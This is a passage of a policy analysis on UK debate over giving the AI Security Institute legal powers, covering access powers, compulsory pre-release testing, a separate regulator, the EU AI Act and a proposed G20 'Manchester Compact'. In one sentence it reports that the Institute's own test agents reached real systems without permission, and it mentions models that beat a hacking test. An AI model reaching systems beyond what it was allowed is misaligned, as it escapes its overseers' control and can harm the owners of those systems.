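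The government added the AI clause after the Commons had passed the bill and peers had examined it in committee. Smith expected 26 October, a week after the government tabled the clause, to be the only real chance to scrutinise it. MPs must still approve any changes the Lords make, but they usually have only a few hours to debate them. The bill had not become law by the end of November. Even after it does, AI developers are unlikely to have to report incidents under the clause until ministers have consulted industry and made the regulations.

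## The dispute over giving the Institute legal powers

The AI clause in the cyber security bill could bring some developers under British inspection because hospitals and power companies depend on their models, but it would not give the Institute any powers of its own. Labour promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the makers of the most powerful models, but on 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for such a law. He argued that Britain could lose access to the models if it passed one. The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had asked developers to let independent experts test their models before release.

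### The promised bill

In May 2024 the Commons science committee found that some developers had not let the Institute test their models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee wanted the next government to name any that had refused. Labour's manifesto, published a few weeks later, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, the new Labour government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and its list of planned bills did not include one on AI.

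According to *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), the press reported that summer that the bill would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. The paper, which the Tony Blair Institute produced with contributors from industry, universities and civil society, warned that some of the commitments would be hard to turn into legal requirements. For example, a court would have no way to tell when a company had broken a promise to consider outside tests "as appropriate".

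In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate the following year. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the new Trump administration. By June they were planning a larger bill that would also deal with copyright, for the next session of Parliament. That session began in 2026, but the government did not introduce the bill.

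Ministers kept open the option of giving the Institute legal powers but did not commit to it. In July 2026 Kanishka Narayan told MPs that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, eWeek reported. He pointed out that the Institute was already getting recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. By September the White House had asked two of the three companies to withhold new models. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne that he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

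At Labour's conference soon afterwards, Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought Narayan was overstating the position. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban. Even if Narayan were right about training in Britain, his argument would not apply to models that companies train in California and sell to British customers.

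In December, Reynolds gave a different reason for not legislating. He said that making independent testing before release a legal duty would be counter-productive (Constantin (2026), *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, citing the Financial Times). The government still has not formally dropped the 2024 promise. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Andy Burnham's plan for an international agreement leaves him free to introduce protections at home before the talks end. But he has not announced a bill or a date for one.

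The case for waiting was respectable in 2024. The joint paper advised the government not to rush, on the grounds that frontier models then posed limited security risks. Little of that case remains, since ministers now cite the Institute's own evidence that cyber capabilities are doubling every few months. In a Commons debate in December 2025, reproduced by Westminster Brief, an MP who had once worked for Ofcom recalled that governments had left the internet alone to encourage innovation, after which a few large companies took over most of it.

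### A founding statute without new powers

People who want to "put the Institute on a statutory footing" often mean different things. The most modest proposal is an Act making it a permanent body with its own legal personality but leaving its dealings with companies voluntary. The Tony Blair Institute and its contributors recommended this in 2024 and suggested the National Data Guardian as a model. The Guardian is a statutory adviser on health data who issues guidance and leaves enforcement to the ICO.

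Ministers could no longer close a statutory body by announcement, and a remit clearly set out in law would be harder to change. The joint paper cautioned against defining the Institute's role solely in terms of national security. Five months later, Kyle moved the role a long way in that direction with an announcement at the Munich Security Conference. If an Act had set the Institute's remit, he might have needed Parliament's agreement.

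The contributors also wanted the Institute to have a mandate to share information with regulators and the public, while protecting trade secrets. For instance, if the Institute found that a model gave dangerous medical advice, it could tell the medicines regulator without first checking whether its agreement with the developer allowed that.

The contributors saw the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as an example of what happens without a statute. An earlier government had meant to make the centre independent but never did, and they thought this had reduced the centre's effectiveness.

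An independent Institute might find it harder to get a prime minister's attention than a team inside the Cabinet Office would. A founding statute would protect the Institute from ministers, who have mostly supported it, but would not help if a developer refused to share a model.

### A power to compel access and information

Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, went further in its November report. It warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee disclosure of incidents or access to new models before release. The lack of a statutory right to see models was among the ten gaps it identified, and it made recommendations on all ten. By convention, the government should reply by mid-January 2027.

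An access power would require a developer to hand over a model or information about one. Ofcom's information notices give Parliament a precedent. To be useful to the Institute, the power would have to cover the version of the model without the usual refusals, the documents on the model's safeguards and the developer's own test results.

The developer would also have to tell the Institute that the model existed, because a right to test models before release would be of little use if the Institute learned of one only the day before launch.

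A law giving the Institute legal powers would be difficult to draft. eWeek notes that it would have to specify whether testers get only the base model or an agent with tools, passwords and network access. A model that can do little harm in a chat window may be able to break into a company's systems when it has a browser and login details. But developers change those tools constantly, so requiring a new submission for every change would overwhelm both them and the Institute.

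The 2024 joint paper proposed applying the rules at first only to well-resourced developers of highly capable models, and leaving details such as thresholds and model access to secondary legislation or expert bodies.

This power would deal with developers that refuse access or provide it late, but it would not let anyone delay a launch. A company could give the Institute everything the law required and still release the model the day after reading the Institute's report.

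### Compulsory testing before release

Under a testing requirement, a model would need an independent evaluation before its release in Britain. The committee identified several gaps, including the lack of independent verification and the lack of safety evidence before release. On 6 December, Reynolds was responding to calls for such a requirement.

Metreweli unexpectedly supported those calls in a speech on 5 December. She asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to open their models to independent testers, according to *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026). Business Quarter reports that she wanted such testing to become an established requirement, as safety assessments are for aircraft and medicines. Her proposals also covered open-weight models, according to the same report, and she said that "released models cannot be recalled."

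She appealed to developers and did not call for a British Act, so she and Reynolds did not quite contradict each other. But her comparisons suggest something stronger than an appeal, because aircraft makers and drug companies cannot sell a product until a regulator has approved it.

A law could require a developer to have its model tested, or require the model to pass. If the law requires only testing, the developer can still release a model that did badly, although it would do so knowing the result. If the model has to pass, somebody must first decide how much danger is acceptable, and testers must be able to show that the model falls below that level, which the Institute's methods cannot yet do reliably.

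Capacity is another problem. The Institute has only about 100 technical staff, while Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them on a single day in September. Metreweli put the Institute's funding at £80 million a year against more than £2 trillion of worldwide spending on AI, or 0.004 per cent. Compulsory testing would be more practical if approved private testers did most of it and the Institute set their standards and checked their work. The 2024 joint paper favoured a market of that kind, though testers paid by developers would need protection against pressure to be lenient.

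### A regulator that uses the Institute's findings

In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for a dedicated AI regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identified harm (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). The group praised the AI Security Institute's technical work but found it "disconnected from regulatory action". In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for an oversight body, one "with teeth" that would regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

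Of the four proposals, only this one would clearly deal with a developer that knows about a serious fault and wants to launch anyway. The Institute could remain a research body and pass its findings to the regulator, which would decide what to do. British aviation works roughly this way. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed without assigning blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces the rules.

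The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also suggested a general duty on developers to prevent harm, like the one health and safety law places on employers, who must work out for themselves what precautions their business needs. Such a duty would go out of date more slowly than a list of required tests. It would still need a regulator, because otherwise nobody would examine a developer's precautions until someone had been hurt and gone to court.

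The four proposals would have made different differences in past cases:

| Episode | Founding statute | Access power | Compulsory testing | Separate regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle narrows the Institute's remit, February 2025 | Parliament might have had to agree | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Google shares Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release, March 2025 | No effect | Earlier access, if the power covered unreleased models | Test before launch | Earlier access, if the regulator demanded it |
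| OpenAI releases GPT-5 while fixing a known attack, August 2025 | No effect | No effect | No effect unless the model had to pass | Could have made the repair a condition of release |
| White House asks companies to withhold models, September 2026 | No effect | Companies caught between two governments | British launch might have been late | Companies caught between two governments |

### Losing access to foreign models

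Reynolds's argument rests on Britain's reliance on American models, which its hospitals, banks and software firms mostly rent through subscriptions and cloud services. If Parliament attached costly conditions to selling these models, a developer could launch them in Britain late or not at all. Criminals and hostile states would still use the best models against British targets, while the people defending British networks would have to use older ones. Reynolds told the BBC that the danger was Britain taking a legal step that meant it "lost access to the frontier models". *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports him saying that dealing with AI risks was "not as easy" as passing a law.

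Officials also fear that the Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created, according to Constantin, who cites the Guardian. The Institute recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. Without early access, it would discover hacking abilities like these no sooner than an attacker with an account.

Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Foreign car makers and drug companies meet British safety rules because they want British customers, and AI developers want those customers too. How far this works depends on what the law demands. OpenAI and Anthropic already give the Institute unreleased models, so a legal duty to do so would add little burden. Requiring each model to pass a test lasting several weeks would burden them much more. Reynolds's argument is therefore strong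 against a demanding licence but fairly weak against a power to require access to models.

Britain also lost access to American models twice in 2026 without having passed any law. The US government caused both interruptions, and the companies' goodwill towards the Institute did not prevent either. This weakens the argument that a voluntary approach protects access. It also suggests that retaliation by Washington is a more serious risk than a company's decision to stay away. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

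Nobody has established how developers would react to a British law. Their reaction would depend on how much they earn in Britain, what compliance would cost, and what the White House would do. Neither ministers nor their critics have published estimates of any of these.

### The European Union as a test

The European Union has already taken the step that Reynolds fears. Its AI Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission enforces them through its AI Office. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, although developers of models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

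All these developers have to document their models. Developers of the most powerful models have extra duties, and the law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. If Britain had a similar notification rule, the Institute would learn that a model existed.

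The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the measures debated in Britain, the European system therefore has a regulator and a power to get access to models, but not compulsory official testing, because the AI Act does not require the AI Office to test or approve a model before release.

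No leading American developer is known to have left the European market because of the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply with the duties. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Developers must comply with the law whether or not they sign the code.

Smith's article against the AI clause cites research that found that more model releases were delayed or withheld in the EU than in Britain. Possible causes include the AI Act and the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Meta withheld some models from Europe in 2024, before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied, complaining that European regulation was unpredictable.

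The European experience is good evidence that such a law need not drive developers away, but Britain cannot rely on it entirely. The Commission has had the power to fine developers for only four months and does not appear to have used it. The EU also has about 450 million people and Britain fewer than 70 million, so a company might accept a burden for the European market that it would refuse for the British one. However, Parliament could ask developers mainly for documents they already prepare for the Commission, which would add little to their costs. The 2024 joint paper advised aligning British rules with European and American ones where possible.

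The comparison is much less useful for judging the officials' worry. The Commission can demand a model that is on sale, while the Institute wants prototypes and weekly conversations with engineers months before release. No public record establishes whether developers show the AI Office as much as they show the Institute, or how early they do so.

The American arrangement is formally voluntary, but since the export order of June, companies have had reason to treat White House requests as commands. Since January 2026, California has also required large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. American companies therefore already work under compulsion, although leaving their own country would be far harder for them than not launching a product in Britain.

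### Trust and candour

The 2024 joint paper supported a statute for the Institute but opposed making it a regulator. It argued that regulatory powers would undermine the Institute's position as a trusted and independent technical body. If the Institute could fine a company, the company's engineers would probably consult lawyers before confiding in it, and the lawyers would advise them to answer only the questions the law requires. The Institute could then know less than before, even if Parliament gave it a right to documents.

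Separating the AI Security Institute from the regulator, the usual answer, solves only part of the problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the AI Security Institute's findings to lead to regulatory action. Once they do, a company that confides in the AI Security Institute is in effect confiding in the regulator, so companies will volunteer less information the more reliably it is passed on.

A law could limit the damage by setting out what the Institute may pass on. For example, the Institute could keep a reported weakness confidential while the developer repaired it, and tell the regulator only if the weakness was serious and the developer planned to launch without repairing it. Candour matters most for faults a company wants to fix, and this rule would largely protect it. Companies would have less reason to be open about faults they preferred to leave unfixed, but there is little sign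 that they are open about those now.

An access power could also stay in reserve. The Institute would keep asking developers for access, and somebody else, perhaps a minister, would use the power only when a developer refused. Most companies would never encounter the power, but they would take the Institute's requests more seriously because it existed.

No one knows whether companies would become less open. They have continued to submit models to the US government since it forced Anthropic's off the market, so compulsion has not ended formal access. That is weak evidence about candour, because a company can submit a model without disclosing its concerns about it.

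### Turning researchers into regulators

Even if companies remained open, enforcement could harm the Institute's own work. When a test result can stop a product worth billions of dollars, the developer will challenge it in court. Testers would have to use standard methods, keep records that could serve as evidence and give the company time to respond. This would take staff away from inventing new attacks, which is what the Institute does best. A fair procedure can also be slow. Ofcom's investigation of X went more than nine months without a provisional decision, and an AI developer might release several models in that time.

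The Institute might also lose staff if it gained legal powers. It attracts researchers who could earn more in industry, partly by offering them interesting research and early access to new models, and some would not want to write enforcement notices. It would also be awkward for the Institute to judge whether a developer had contained a test properly, because its own agents reached real systems without permission in July.

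These are good reasons not to make the Institute the regulator, but the main proposals of 2026 do not require that. The Ada Lovelace Institute, for example, proposed a separate body. The remaining objection is that a separate regulator would need its own technical experts to judge the AI Security Institute's findings, and would compete with the Institute and the companies for the same few people. The 2024 joint paper suggested letting existing regulators share the Institute's tools and knowledge, and a new regulator could do the same. Its staff would then need to understand an evaluation well enough to act on it, but not to design one. Britain has not tried to recruit such a team, so nobody knows whether it could.

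### Limited reach abroad

Reynolds also argued that proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules (Constantin). Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and most of the foreign websites Ofcom has fined have not paid. A British order to halt a model would not affect copies running in American data centres, from which an AI agent could still attack a British company.

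The comparison with Ofcom's fines is misleading because most of those fell on small companies that had few ties to Britain and could use an address in Belize to avoid enforcement. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and many paying customers in Britain, so all three would find it much harder to ignore a British regulator. A power to demand information would also be useful even if the Institute had no power over foreign data centres. If the Institute learned two months before a launch that the model could find flaws in hospital software, the NCSC could help hospitals fix them in time.

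The objection is much more convincing for Chinese open-weight models. A company in Hangzhou could publish a model's weights without selling anything in Britain, and British users could download them the same day. Parliament could forbid British firms to use the model, but it could not force the developer to have it tested. Britain needs the cooperation of other governments, especially China's, to oversee these models, which are only months behind the frontier.

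### The Manchester Compact

The government's alternative is an international agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham will host its summit in Manchester that November (Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). He wants the leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" there. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would rest on four "guardrails":

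- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors

None of these is binding yet. Countries will first discuss the standards the Institute is preparing for the Miami meeting, and companies can decline Burnham's offer of help with evaluations.

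Agreement in Manchester would not necessarily change that. G20 leaders normally issue declarations, which are political promises, and the group has no inspectors or court to enforce them. It also works by consensus, so the United States or China could insist on weaker wording. If the Compact were like the Bletchley and Seoul statements, a developer could breach it without legal penalty.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a global convention on AI safety and has asked for evidence on how Britain could help to secure one in 2027. A convention could bind the states that ratified it, but it would not change the law inside Britain until Parliament passed an Act to implement it. So it would not by itself give the Institute a right to see a model or oblige a developer to report an incident.

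The plan does have an advantage over a British law. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover Chinese open-weight models that Parliament cannot reach. It would also reduce the risk of losing access, because a developer could not avoid the rules by staying out of one country. Metreweli was cautiously hopeful about talking to hostile states, describing adversaries as "often just as concerned by the extraordinary changes in our world" in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026* (Metreweli, 2026). Concerned states may still fail to agree, particularly on letting foreign experts examine their best models.

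The guardrails on incidents and independent checks are close to what Reynolds refused to put into law. If other countries accept them, Britain will need a legal duty to report and a power to inspect to meet its own commitments. Ministers are therefore objecting mainly to the timing, since they do not want Britain to act first and alone.

Parliament could meet this objection by passing an access power now and letting ministers bring it into force once enough other countries had similar rules. Britain would then have a law ready when the talks ended, instead of starting to draft one in November 2027. But ministers might never bring the power into force. In 2017 Parliament passed a law requiring age checks on pornography sites, and two years later the government abandoned the scheme without bringing it into force.
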